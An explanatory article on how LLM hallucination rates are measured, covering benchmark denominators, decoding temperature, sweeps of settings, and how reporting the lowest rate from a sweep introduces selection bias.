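# Best-case hallucination rates: what the lowest figure from a sweep of settings shows, and how selection biases it

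## What a hallucination rate measures, and why one model has many

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of what it writes is false or unsupported, and it can state an invented date as fluently as a real one. Researchers call such output a hallucination. To measure how often it occurs, they run the model on a benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks with fixed scoring rules. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's answers that the benchmark counts as false or unsupported.

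A model's hallucination rate depends on which answers the scorers count and on the conditions under which they run the model. Rankings often give only one rate per model, which makes it look like a fixed property of the model. A tester who tries many conditions gets many rates, and may then publish only the lowest.

### The fraction and its denominator

Every hallucination rate is a fraction, with the bad answers on top. What goes underneath varies from one benchmark to the next.

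Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) on questions about supplied documents. Some of these are probe questions, which ask about something the documents don't contain, so any specific answer is invented. A probe may ask about an entity that appears nowhere in the documents, or about an optional field that one document lacks. The right response is to say that the information is absent. Roig's fabrication rate is the share of probe questions to which a model gives an invented answer instead.

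That choice has a large effect on the number. In Roig's main results, Llama 3.1 70B fabricated on 53% of the probe questions. On questions whose answer did appear in a single document, it went wrong 10% of the time. Across both kinds of question combined, the error rate is 32%. All three figures describe the same model under the same conditions, and a writer could call any of them its hallucination rate.

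Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, asks models to summarise more than 7,700 articles. A second model scores each summary for consistency with its article, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The prompt also gives the model a sentence to use if it declines to summarise an article. Vectara excludes declined articles from the hallucination rate and separately reports an answer rate, the percentage of articles that the model summarised.

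A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining hard articles, so the answer rate is needed too. Suppose a model summarises 1,000 articles and 100 of the summaries fail, a rate of 10%. If it instead declines the 100 hardest articles, 60 of which it would have got wrong, it has 40 failures in 900 summaries, or 4.4%. The model is no better at summarising, and only the drop in its answer rate from 100% to 90% reveals the change. Vectara's chart of the 25 lowest rates includes only models with an answer rate of at least 95%, which limits how far a model can rise in the ranking by refusing alone.

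Refusals count for more in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall without documents or web search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote it for the testing company Artificial Analysis. Their instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A grading model then sorts each response into one of four classes: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With *p* partially correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions, the hallucination rate is

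$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The denominator leaves out correct answers because the fraction is meant to capture what a model does when it does not know the answer. Of the questions the model did not answer correctly, it measures the share where the model asserted something false. This is worth measuring, but it is very different from the chance that a given answer is wrong.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that MiniCPM5-2B, a small model from the open-source group OpenBMB, attempted 29% of the questions and answered 8% of all questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was −12, so it answered about 20% of all questions incorrectly. The current edition of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort level with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies about 12% incorrect.

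| | MiniCPM5-2B | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 8% | 79% |
| Incorrect, as a share of all questions | 20% | 12% |
| Incorrect, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 22% | 57% |

The last row is the hallucination rate as the benchmark defines it, and on that row the small model looks far better. Yet it gave more false answers, and of the questions it attempted it got roughly seven in ten wrong. (The two models sat slightly different exams. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions in October 2026, which lowered most models' scores, so the change if anything works against Claude in this comparison.)

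A model can have the lowest hallucination rate because it hardly answers at all. Before the October revision, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The next lowest was 12%. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), MiniCPM5-1B declined the vast majority of the questions and had a net score of −1. Together, the 1% rate and the net score imply that it answered at most about one question in a hundred correctly. When a user asked on the model's forum whether the result was a mistake, OpenBMB replied that a small model can get such a rate by refusing often, and that the figure needs to be read together with answer rate and accuracy. MiniCPM5-1B no longer has the lowest rate on the current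 page, where two of Google's Gemini 4 models share the lowest rate of 4% and a 1.7-billion-parameter model is next at 8%.

Roig's fabrication rate has a similar weakness. A model that replied "not in the documents" to every question would fabricate on 0% of the probes but be useless. Roig therefore reports accuracy on the ordinary questions separately.

### Temperature

Even with the denominator fixed, one model has many hallucination rates, because the rate also depends on the settings used to run it. Testers most readily vary temperature, the decoding setting that controls how randomly the model picks each next token.

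Before writing a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of writing that token is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by a small *T* stretches the gaps between scores, so the leading token takes nearly all the probability. A larger *T* shrinks the gaps and gives the others a chance. At *T* = 0 the division is impossible, and by convention the software simply takes the likeliest token.

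Suppose a user asks in which month a lease ends, but the documents contain no such lease. Suppose also that only three tokens could start the answer: "No" with a score of 2, "March" with 1 and "June" with 0. Their probabilities at the four temperatures Roig used are as follows.

| Temperature | "No" | "March" | "June" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 91.8% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 77.1% | 18.5% | 4.4% |
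| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

At temperature 0 this model never invents a month, and at 1.0 it does so a third of the time. If the scores of "No" and "March" were swapped, it would invent a month every time at temperature 0 and give the honest answer about a quarter of the time at 1.0. A low temperature makes a model more consistent, but whether it also makes the model more truthful depends on which answer has the higher score, and that differs between questions and between models. Real answers also contain many tokens, and the model samples each one in turn.

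At temperature 0, a model can get stuck repeating a phrase it has just written if that phrase is the most likely continuation. Coherence loss is output that loops or runs on until the software cuts it off at the length limit. Roig tracks it separately from fabrication because a user who gets looping output has received no usable answer.

### Settings, runs and sweeps

The platform is the hardware and serving software on which a model runs. It can affect the output because different chips and programs round their arithmetic slightly differently, and a tiny difference can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Roig found a large difference between two platforms in only one case, and he suspected that it came from different versions of the serving software.

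Besides temperature and platform, the rate can depend on the wording of the prompt, access to tools, and reasoning effort, meaning how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Artificial Analysis lists the same model once for each effort level, so Claude Fable 5.2 appears with 79%, 78% and 77% of answers correct. OpenAI charted the rates of its GPT-5-era models with web browsing off and on. On FActScore, a test that breaks long answers into single facts and checks them, the lowest rate for any of these models was 3.7% with browsing off and 1.0% with it on.

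A setting is one combination of temperature, platform, prompt, reasoning effort and everything else the tester fixes. A run is one pass of the model through the question set at one setting. A sweep is a test of the same model at many settings.

A sweep over four temperatures and three platforms forms a grid of 4 × 3 = 12 cells, each with its own hallucination rate. At eight runs per cell, the number Roig used, one model at one document length takes 96 runs. Varying the prompt two ways and the effort level three ways would increase the 12 cells to 72. Few testers have the resources to fill such a grid. Roig's temperature analysis covers 90 of the 216 possible combinations of model, document length and platform, so many of his models have fewer than 12 cells.

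The best-case rate is the lowest rate measured at any setting in a sweep. Roig tested GLM 4.5, the strongest model in his study, with documents totalling about 32,000 tokens. At temperature 0, its fabrication rate was 1.59% on NVIDIA's H200 chips and 1.88% on AMD's MI300X. The lowest rate in the sweep was 1.19%, which Roig reports in his best-case table and describes as the floor.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

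A measured rate is an estimate of the true rate, which the model would show at that setting over an unlimited supply of similar questions and runs. The two differ because any question set is only a sample and because the model's output varies. For example, two of Roig's servers with the same H200 chips, running the same model at temperature 0, produced fabrication rates of 24.01% and 21.63%.

It follows that a best-case rate such as 1.19% could be standing in for any of three quantities:

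- the lowest measured rate, which is what the sweep recorded in its winning cell;
- the true rate at the best setting, which is what the model can really achieve if someone configures it as well as possible;
- the true rate at the setting people use, which may be whatever default the software came with.

The difference between the last two rates is real, because someone who found the better setting would get fewer fabrications. The difference between the lowest measured rate and the true rate at the best setting comes from luck, so no choice of setting will provide that further reduction.

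Picking the best of several results partly selects for luck. Imagine a commuter who tries twelve routes to work, one each morning, and reports her quickest time, 21 minutes, as the length of her commute. Some routes may well be shorter than others, but the quickest trip probably also had green lights and a clear road, so the same route will more often than not take longer when she drives it again. Even if all twelve routes were equally good, one morning would still be the quickest. The error comes from choosing that trip to report, even though she timed every trip honestly.

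Selection bias arises when a result is reported because it was the best of several noisy ones. Such a result is better on average than a repeat would be. The best hallucination rate is the lowest, so the bias makes the reported figure too low. The setting with the lowest measured rate may not even be the one with the lowest true rate. The remedy is to test the chosen setting on held-out questions, meaning fresh ones that played no part in choosing it. Extra runs on the old questions help less because they average out the randomness of decoding, but the setting may still score well only because it happens to suit those questions.

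There are three views on which hallucination rate a report should print. The first is that it should print the lowest rate, because that shows how a model does under the best conditions. The second is that it should print the rate at ordinary settings, because those are the settings readers will use. The third is that a tester may search for the best setting, but should then print the rate measured at that setting on new questions.

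Much of the disagreement depends on facts. If selection bias is a few hundredths of a percentage point, the lowest measured rate will be nearly the same as the rate on fresh questions, and there is little reason to insist on the latter. If temperature and platform barely change how often a model fabricates, the best and ordinary settings will have similar rates, and most of the differences a sweep finds will be noise. If users cannot find the best setting, or cannot select it in the product they bought, even a perfectly measured best case will not describe the model as they use it.

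## The case for reporting the lowest rate

The best-case table in Roig's March 2026 study gives each model's lowest fabrication rate but not the setting that produced it. Roig wanted to know how often a model still invents answers under the most favorable setting tested.

### The sweep behind the table

The questions come from RIKER, a benchmark that Roig had introduced shortly before in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026). A program fills a database with invented facts about leases, sales agents and employees, then writes the documents from templates without using a language model. The same people recur across documents, so the agent who closes a lease may also appear in a staff evaluation. Many other benchmarks start from existing documents and pay people to write down the answers.

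The facts exist before the documents do, so the program has the answer to every question and a record of what the documents leave out. For a probe question about someone who appears in none of the documents, the program takes an unused name from the pool that supplied the real ones, so the missing person sounds as plausible as anyone else. Software then checks each response against the answer key and always gives the same response the same score, so the grader adds no noise when a tester compares settings.

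In the March study, Roig ran 35 models at four temperatures on three platforms (NVIDIA H200, AMD MI300X and Intel Gaudi 3). He also used three context lengths, the amount of text the model receives at once, of roughly 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. In the earlier RIKER paper, the shortest of these held 110 documents and the longest 637. The March study took more than 4,000 runs and 172 billion tokens.

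| Best-case fabrication rates | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 35 | 26 | 11 |
| Lowest | 1.19% | 3.19% | 10.25% |
| Median | 25.8% | 30.1% | 41.0% |
| Models below 10% | 7 | 5 | 0 |

GLM 4.5 has the lowest rate at 32K and at 128K. At 32K, GLM 4.5 Air has the second lowest, 3.37%, and IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny has the highest, 78.27%. The three columns cover different groups of models, which exaggerates the jump in the lowest rate at 200K. GLM 4.5 is missing from the 200K column because it cannot take that much text. Qwen3 Next 80B, which has the lowest rate at 200K, rose more gradually, from 7.04% at 32K to 7.99% at 128K and 10.25% at 200K.

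### Why print the minimum?

Roig reports the lowest rate because he wants to show that tuning does not get rid of fabrication. If he had tested every model at one temperature, a critic could reply that he had picked the wrong temperature. Reporting the lowest rate addresses that objection for every temperature and platform in the sweep.

Selection bias even helps here. Write $p_s$ for a model's true rate at setting $s$ and $\hat p_s$ for the measured rate. The lowest measured rate can never be higher than the measured rate at any particular setting. If each measurement is right on average, it follows that

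$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_s \hat p_s\right] \le \min_s p_s$$

On average, the lowest measured rate is at or below the best true rate, so it tends to understate fabrication. If it is still far from zero, it supports the argument that fabrication persists. The median model's rate, 25.8%, is well above zero. This bias also doesn't weaken the claim that none of the 11 models got below 10% at 200K. The lowest rate there was 10.25%, only a quarter of a point above the threshold, but correcting for the bias would raise it.

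Selecting the lowest rate from a sweep of settings biases the figure downward. The lowest rate is therefore good evidence that a problem remains after tuning, but that doesn't make it a good score for a model. The bias favours claims that praise a model, such as "GLM 4.5 fabricates only 1.19% of the time". It also favours the claim that "seven of 35 models stay below 10%", though that one is fairly secure because the seventh model is at 7.04% and the eighth at 12.20%.

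Another argument for reporting the minimum is that it is fairer, since any single temperature suits some models better than others. In the earlier RIKER paper, Roig ran all 33 models at a temperature of 0.4. He also found a much worse handicap in Meta's two Llama 4 models, which worked properly only on NVIDIA hardware. They produced nothing but replacement characters on AMD hardware and kept generating text until cut off on Intel hardware. A ranking from the AMD servers alone would have put both models at the bottom because of a fault in how they were run. Taking each model's best result automatically excludes such failures.

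Smaller differences can also change a ranking. When Roig chose the setting that gave each model its highest overall accuracy at 32K, MiniMax M2.1 had a lower fabrication rate than GLM 4.5 Air, 5.26% against 5.75%. When he chose settings to minimise fabrication, GLM 4.5 Air had the lower rate, 3.37% against 5.06%. The second comparison is more relevant to judging which model can better avoid inventing things.

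Reporting the lowest rate is fair only if every model gets the same number of tries. Many of Roig's models had fewer than twelve cells, and so fewer chances to produce a low rate.

The last argument for reporting the lowest rate is that serious users tune their settings. A company that plans to put thousands of document questions a day through one model can try a few temperatures first, so the rate at the default setting may never apply to it. This is reasonable, but a company would rarely tune for fabrication alone. It also wants correct answers to ordinary questions, and the setting that minimises fabrication is often not the most accurate one. For GLM 4.5, the lowest fabrication rate was 1.19%, but the most accurate setting had a rate of 1.88%, and a company that tuned sensibly could well choose that setting.

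### The analogy with eliciting dangerous capabilities

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, also look for the best case, a practice called capability elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines it as finding the score a model could reach with about as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would put in. That work might be fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), better prompts or more computing time per answer. On one hacking benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, researchers raised performance up to 20-fold with techniques that included giving the model tools and having it reason step by step. A developer who relied on the score without these techniques would have badly underestimated the model.

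*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes a similar case for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. It argues that measuring average performance takes large samples, whereas testers who want to find out what the best agents can do should help them past incidental obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, because what agents can do only in favourable conditions today may soon be common. *Frontier Lag* (2026) is closer to the fairness argument. It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which results on certain agentic tasks depended much more on the elicitation method than on the model version. A badly configured test could therefore rank a newer model below an older one.

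Some reviewers now expect developers to justify their efforts to avoid underestimating a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 50% on this criterion. The framework named prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as its methods, but gave no evidence that these would match what an attacker might try.

The case for judging each model at its best applies fairly well to hallucination rates when the question is what a model can do if someone configures it well, because declining to invent an answer is an ability that a poor setting can hide.

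The analogy with hacking evaluations fails because the risks differ. A hacking evaluator looks for the highest score because high scores are the dangerous ones. If luck inflates the result, the developer adds safeguards that weren't strictly necessary. The lowest hallucination rate is the least harmful result, so luck makes the model look safer than it is. An equally cautious evaluator of hallucinations would report the highest rate in the sweep. Also, a single successful break-in shows that a model can break in, but one good set of runs doesn't show that its fabrication rate is low.

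The definition of elicitation is useful for hallucination testing in that it ties the amount of effort to a particular person. That person is the attacker in a hacking test and would be the customer in a test of a document assistant, where the right amount of tuning would be whatever the customer could be expected to do. Without such a limit, the search for better settings has no natural end. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, and leaves open how much elicitation is enough.

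### Is the lowest rate a floor?

The 1.19% for GLM 4.5 is the lowest rate in one sweep, and the model's real minimum could be higher or lower. Roig calls his best-case rates "the floor", though the word ordinarily means a level that nothing can go below.

The lowest rate a model can achieve could be below the lowest figure in a sweep, because the sweep covers only certain settings. Roig notes that he tested nothing between temperatures of 0 and 0.4, the widest gap in his range, and suggests that testing finer steps there might reveal a better balance. He also varied only temperature and platform. A different prompt, or a mode in which the model reasons before it answers, might do better than any combination he tested.

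GLM 4.5's true lowest rate could be higher than 1.19%, because that figure is an estimate. Roig's percentages at 32K mostly fit 1,008 answers per setting, or 126 probe questions asked eight times each. If so, GLM 4.5 invented 12 answers at its best setting. If its true rate were 1.5% at every setting tested, the lowest measured rate would usually fall below 1.5% by chance, and the reported floor would be lower than the model's true rate at any of those settings.

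The earlier RIKER paper has a good example of how a low rate can mislead. There Roig measured a fabrication rate of 0.0% for GLM 4.5 at 32K and called it perfect hallucination resistance. But that test had only about 11 probe questions, each asked eight times, for 88 answers. If the true rate were 1.19% and the answers were independent, the chance of seeing no fabrication at all would be

$$(1-0.0119)^{88} \approx 0.35$$

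Repeated answers to the same question tend to agree, which makes a clean sheet likelier still. When Roig gave the model four larger sets of 150 probe questions, its rate was between 1.2% and 2.7%, with an average of 2.1%. (The paper's text places this test at 128K and its table of experiments at 32K. The token counts fit 32K.)

The 0.0% rate does not show that GLM 4.5 never fabricates, and the 1.19% rate calls for some of the same caution, although it is based on many more answers. "The lowest rate observed in this sweep" would be a more accurate label than "floor". It would also limit Roig's main argument to what his evidence supports. He showed that changing the temperature and the hardware does not remove fabrication, which leaves open what other changes might do.

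### The caveat that readers miss

Roig writes in his conclusion that rates in practice will be higher than his best-case figures, because each figure comes from the temperature that minimises fabrication for that model. He thinks practitioners are unlikely to know that temperature without running their own benchmarks, and adds that using it often sacrifices some overall accuracy. This is a substantial concession, since it undercuts the argument that serious users tune their settings. Yet the abstract, which is all that many readers see, qualifies the 1.19% only with the words "at best".

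The programming blog learncodecamp's summary of the study also kept the "best-case" label but left out the warning about practitioners. Its comparison table lists GLM 4.5 with 97.40% overall accuracy and 1.19% fabrication at 32K, as if one configuration had produced both. In Roig's main results, the setting with 97.40% accuracy had a fabrication rate of 1.88%. The table also pairs Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy of 69.76% with a fabrication rate of 49.50%, but the rate at that setting was 53.04%.

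The blog also estimates that a system handling 10,000 document questions a day would produce about 119 fabricated answers at the 1.19% rate. That is true only if all 10,000 questions are about something missing from the documents. If one in ten were, the figure would be about 12. So the summary makes the model look better in one place and worse in another, in both cases because it leaves out the conditions that apply to the number.

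### The same benchmark with averages

*Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*, a June 2026 report by the technology analysis firm Signal65, takes a different approach to the same benchmark. Signal65 describes the report as commissioned research and part of an ongoing collaboration with Kamiwaza, Roig's employer. Signal65 also supplied computing power for Roig's March study, so the report is not an independent check.

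Lewis (2026) tested 91 models at 32K, 72 at 128K and 54 at 200K, counting variants of the same model separately. Lewis ran each configuration several times and reported the average, and does not mention choosing a best result. Models with a "thinking" mode, in which they reason before answering, have separate entries for thinking on and off. Each rate is therefore tied to a named configuration, which is better than a lowest rate whose configuration is not named, but the report does not state the temperature.

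Lewis gives accuracy on the probe questions, and subtracting it from 100% gives an approximate fabrication rate to set beside Roig's minimum.

| Model at 32K | Roig, lowest | Lewis, average |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.6% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 50.7% |

All 35 of Roig's models appear in both reports, and the median difference at 32K is about one percentage point, so for most of these models reporting the minimum gave similar results to reporting an average. DeepSeek V3.1 is the big exception. It is also the only model whose results clearly differed between Roig's platforms. Its rate at 32K was inflated on the AMD hardware, and an average that included those runs could well be near 14%. If that explains the difference, the minimum is the better measure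 of the model itself.

Three models, Qwen3 Next 80B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B, have averages below Roig's minimum. An average cannot be lower than the lowest rate that went into it, so these averages must include runs from outside his sweep, at least one of them with a rate below what he called the floor.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super got 30.1% of the probe questions right at 32K with thinking off and 98.0% with it on. A tester who swept only the temperature with thinking off might have reported a lowest hallucination rate near 70%, when turning thinking on would have brought it down to 2%. Thinking doesn't always help. Qwen3.6-27B's score fell from 85.6% to 71.6% with it on.

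Some newer models also do better at 200K, where none of the 11 models in Roig's study stayed below 10%. In June, 18 of the 54 entries got more than 90% of the probe questions right at that length, and Qwen3.5-397B with thinking on got 99.7%.

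## The case for reporting the rate at ordinary settings

Someone choosing a model for a document assistant wants to know how often it will invent answers in use. Advocates of reporting the rate at ordinary settings think a published hallucination rate should predict this. They want the tester to choose a setting that users are likely to have, fix it before running any tests, and report whatever rate results.

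Fixing the setting first removes the selection bias. If the tester chose setting $s$ without looking at any results, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p_s] = p_s$$

and the measured rate is right on average. Luck can still push it up or down, but the procedure no longer favours the lucky results. The order matters, though. A tester who runs twelve settings and afterwards decides that the one with the lowest rate was the ordinary one has the same bias as before.

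This approach also takes fewer runs. A single setting takes eight of Roig's runs, while a full grid takes 96. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each, found that the net score hardly varied, and settled on just one run per model.

The difficulty is in deciding which setting is ordinary.

### Four meanings of "typical"

The simplest choice is to test every model at the same setting, such as temperature 0, though users may run the models at quite different settings. The usual advice for factual work is to set the temperature to 0, but after his sweep Roig recommended 0.4 or 0.7 in many cases, as a better balance between accuracy, fabrication and coherence loss. Two careful companies could therefore run the same model at different temperatures, each following reasonable advice.

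A tester can instead use each maker's recommended default settings. Temperature and reasoning effort then differ between models, but each model runs as it would for a customer who changes nothing.

Another candidate is the mean or median over a sweep, but either one depends on which settings the tester included. (Averaging repeated runs at one setting, as Lewis did in the Signal65 report, only reduces noise.) For example, DeepSeek V3.1's results were inflated on AMD hardware. At 32K and temperature 0, its fabrication rate was 6.35% on Roig's NVIDIA servers and 14.38% on his AMD servers. The mean is 10.4%, a rate that neither platform produced. A median is usually little affected by a few bad results, but it would not help much if half the results came from the faulty platform.

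Finally, a tester could weight each setting by how much people use it. If $w_s$ is the share of real questions that a model answers at setting $s$, the rate across all users is

$$\sum_s w_s\,p_s$$

This is the quantity to report under the second view. If nine in ten questions went to the NVIDIA servers, DeepSeek V3.1's rate would be 7.2% instead of 10.4%. The other meanings amount to guesses about the weights. Choosing a common setting or a default gives that setting all the weight, and a plain mean weights every setting equally.

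Use also varies in ways unrelated to decoding, such as document length. GLM 4.6 fabricated on 7.04% of probe questions at 32K and 71.62% at 200K, using the most accurate setting for each length. A company that sent it 90% of its questions with 32K documents and 10% with 200K documents would see a rate of about 13.5%, nearly double the 32K figure. To predict that rate well, an evaluator would need to match the company's document lengths as well as its temperature.

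Outside evaluators rarely know how often people use each setting, because only the companies that serve the models can see this. The maker's default is probably the best substitute for that data, because users get it unless they change it.

### What current benchmarks do

In practice, evaluators mix these approaches. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and code. They required the models to cite sources and checked whether the sources supported the claims. They set the temperature to 0 for most models to reduce random variation. OpenAI's GPT models ran at the default temperature because they offered no control over it. Gemini 3 ran at its default of 1.0 because Google strongly advises against changing it, warning that lower values can cause looping or worse performance, especially on hard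 mathematical and reasoning tasks.

HalluHard therefore uses the same temperature for all models, with some exceptions. In a side test of two models, temperature made almost no difference to the average rate. For reasoning effort, Fan and colleagues mostly used the makers' defaults, which were medium for GPT-5.2-thinking and high for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The rule for AA-Omniscience is similar. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models that reason before answering run at temperature 0.6 and other models at 0, unless the laboratory that made the model recommends otherwise. The same document lists identical conditions, including temperature settings, among the company's principles. The exception for laboratories' recommendations is sensible, but it means the conditions are only roughly identical. Models answer each of the 3,000 questions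 once, without tools.

The August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, part of the previous leaderboard with 1,000 short documents, used a temperature of 0. Vectara's announcement of the current leaderboard includes the whole prompt but no temperature, so readers can't confirm from it that the setting is still 0.

Even the old leaderboard's settings were less uniform than they seem. Vectara ran some models through their makers' own services, some through resellers such as Together AI and Replicate, and others by loading the published weights. It also listed GPT-5 models, which according to Fan and colleagues do not let the user set a temperature. If that was already true in August 2025, the blanket statement about temperature 0 can't have applied to them.

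| Benchmark | Temperature | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard | 0 for most models; default for GPT; 1.0 for Gemini 3 | Cite a source for every factual claim |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 0, or 0.6 for reasoning models; the laboratory's recommendation overrides both | Answer only if confident (as described for the original version) |
| Vectara, August 2025 | 0 | Stick to the passage |
| Vectara, current | Not given in the announcement | Use only the passage and do not infer; a set sentence for declining |

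The prompts in the last column are arguably the least ordinary part of these tests. Few people who ask a chatbot a factual question also tell it to abstain rather than guess. Vectara's instructions are closer to what a company might give a document assistant, but a company would write its own. Each prompt contains a stronger request for care than a casual user would make, so the measured rates may well be lower than those a casual user would see at any temperature.

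### The settings behind headline figures

Even when a benchmark fixes the setting for each entry, its top result can be a best case, because a model listed at several settings has several chances to come first. Artificial Analysis lists each reasoning effort separately, so Claude Fable 5.2 takes the first three places on AA-Omniscience, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64. Two Gemini 4 models share the lowest hallucination rate, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high. A reader who wants the ordinary rate has to know which effort is the maker's default and find that row.

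Leaderboards sometimes have no row for a model's default setting. On Vectara's old leaderboard, OpenAI's o3-mini appeared only at high effort, where its rate of 0.8% tied for third place. GPT-5 had one row at high effort, with a rate of 1.4%, and another at minimal effort, with 4.9%. The o4-mini model did have a default row, with no effort specified, and it had the lowest of the model's three rates at 4.6%, compared with 5.1% at high effort and 6.8% at low.

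Web search matters at least as much. OpenAI was right to chart its GPT-5-era models both with and without browsing, because people use them both ways. Writers who quote the figures need to state the conditions too. Fan and colleagues do this when they argue that older tests have become too easy. They cite a hallucination rate of around 1% *without* browsing for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, a test of long answers, and 95.1% accuracy *with* web search for GPT-5-thinking on the short questions of SimpleQA. Without those two phrases, the figures would look like results from one configuration.

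The headline rate for HalluHard itself is about 30%, from Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, which the abstract identifies as the strongest configuration. Deciding whether search counts as ordinary also decides which of two leading models looks better:

| Average hallucination rate on HalluHard | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

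GPT-5.2-thinking has a lower rate than Claude Opus 4.5 without search but a higher rate with it. Fan and colleagues could not have made search a common setting for all their models, because the open-weight models had no built-in search in their makers' services and the automatic judge could not open the links returned by Google's search tool.

### GLM 4.5 at 32K

GLM 4.5 has four different fabrication rates at 32K in Roig's study. The counts below again assume 1,008 answers per setting.

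| Rate | Invented answers per 1,008 | How Roig obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19% | 12 | Lowest at any temperature on any platform |
| 1.29% | 13 | Comparison of 32K with 128K, at the "best-performing" setting |
| 1.59% | 16 | NVIDIA H200, temperature 0 |
| 1.88% | 19 | AMD MI300X, temperature 0; also the most accurate setting |

GLM 4.5's highest rate is 58% above its lowest, but the difference is only about seven invented answers per thousand questions, and the model ranks first among the 35 on any of the four figures. The relative difference is more useful to a company that buys the model, because the company should plan for roughly 19 invented answers per 1,000 questions about missing information instead of 12.

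A tester who had chosen temperature 0 in advance would have reported 1.59% or 1.88%, depending on the servers. Roig argues that the platform makes no meaningful difference, and says he will therefore report the mean across platforms from then on. At temperature 0, that mean would be about 1.7%. His main results instead show each model at its most accurate setting, which for GLM 4.5 was on the AMD servers.

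The 1.29% fabrication rate for GLM 4.5 is odd. Roig describes the same selection rule for the comparison table as for his main results, and both list the model with 97.40% overall accuracy at 32K, so the fabrication rates should match, but they don't. The rates also differ for three more of the 26 models in the comparison: MiniMax M2.1, GLM 4.5 Air and DeepSeek V3. In all four cases, the comparison table has the lower rate.

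For two of these models, Roig's platform-by-platform results suggest that the discrepancies arose because the table pairs the accuracy from one setting with the fabrication rate from another. The table lists DeepSeek V3 with an accuracy of 79.98%, its result on NVIDIA hardware at temperature 0, and a fabrication rate of 28.57%, its result on AMD hardware. GLM 4.5 Air's fabrication rate of 3.37% also matches its AMD result, but its accuracy there was 91.24%, and the table gives 92.45%. The discrepancies are mostly small, and such mistakes are easy to make with so many cells, whereas a tester who fixes one setting in advance has only one rate per model to copy.

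For seven models, Roig's results allow a direct comparison between the lowest rate and the rates at temperature 0.

| Fabrication rate at 32K | Lowest anywhere | H200, temperature 0 | MI300X, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 1.59% | 1.88% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.37% | 5.70% | 3.37% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 8.68% | 7.04% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.20% | 14.93% | 13.00% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.82% | 20.24% |
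| Qwen3 235B FP8 | 23.31% | 25.25% | 24.31% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26.49% | 28.87% | 28.57% |

All three columns rank the seven models in the same order, so a reader could use any column to find which one fabricates least, though the models are far enough apart that this is an easy test. The choice of column matters more for the rates themselves, especially the low ones. On the H200, the temperature-0 rate is 69% above the lowest rate for GLM 4.5 Air and 34% above it for GLM 4.5, but only about 9% above it for DeepSeek V3. The difference between the best and ordinary rates is proportionally largest for the models with the lowest rates, which are the ones headlines tend to quote.

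### Is one setting fair to every model?

The main objection to the second view is that a common setting favours the models that suit it. For example, a tester who insisted on temperature 0 would be measuring Gemini 3 at a setting that Google warns customers to avoid. Temperature 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in only 42 of the 90 combinations that Roig analysed. A company that knows a leaderboard uses temperature 0 can also tune its model to behave well there, even if most of its customers use another value.

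Defenders of the second view can reply by testing each model at its maker's default setting instead of a common one. Defaults are public and the maker chose them, so it has little reason to call the test unfair. If a company changes its default to get a better score, everyone who leaves the setting alone gets the improvement too. A lower minimum in a sweep doesn't help those users unless someone tells them which setting produces it.

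This reply is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but when each model runs at its own default, a difference between two rates no longer comes from the models alone. HalluHard compares GPT-5.2-thinking at medium effort with Claude Opus 4.5 at high effort, which is partly a comparison of how much reasoning each company gives customers by default. That may not matter to a buyer, who gets the model and the default together, but a researcher who wants to know which training method reduces fabrication should prefer settings that are as equal as the models allow.

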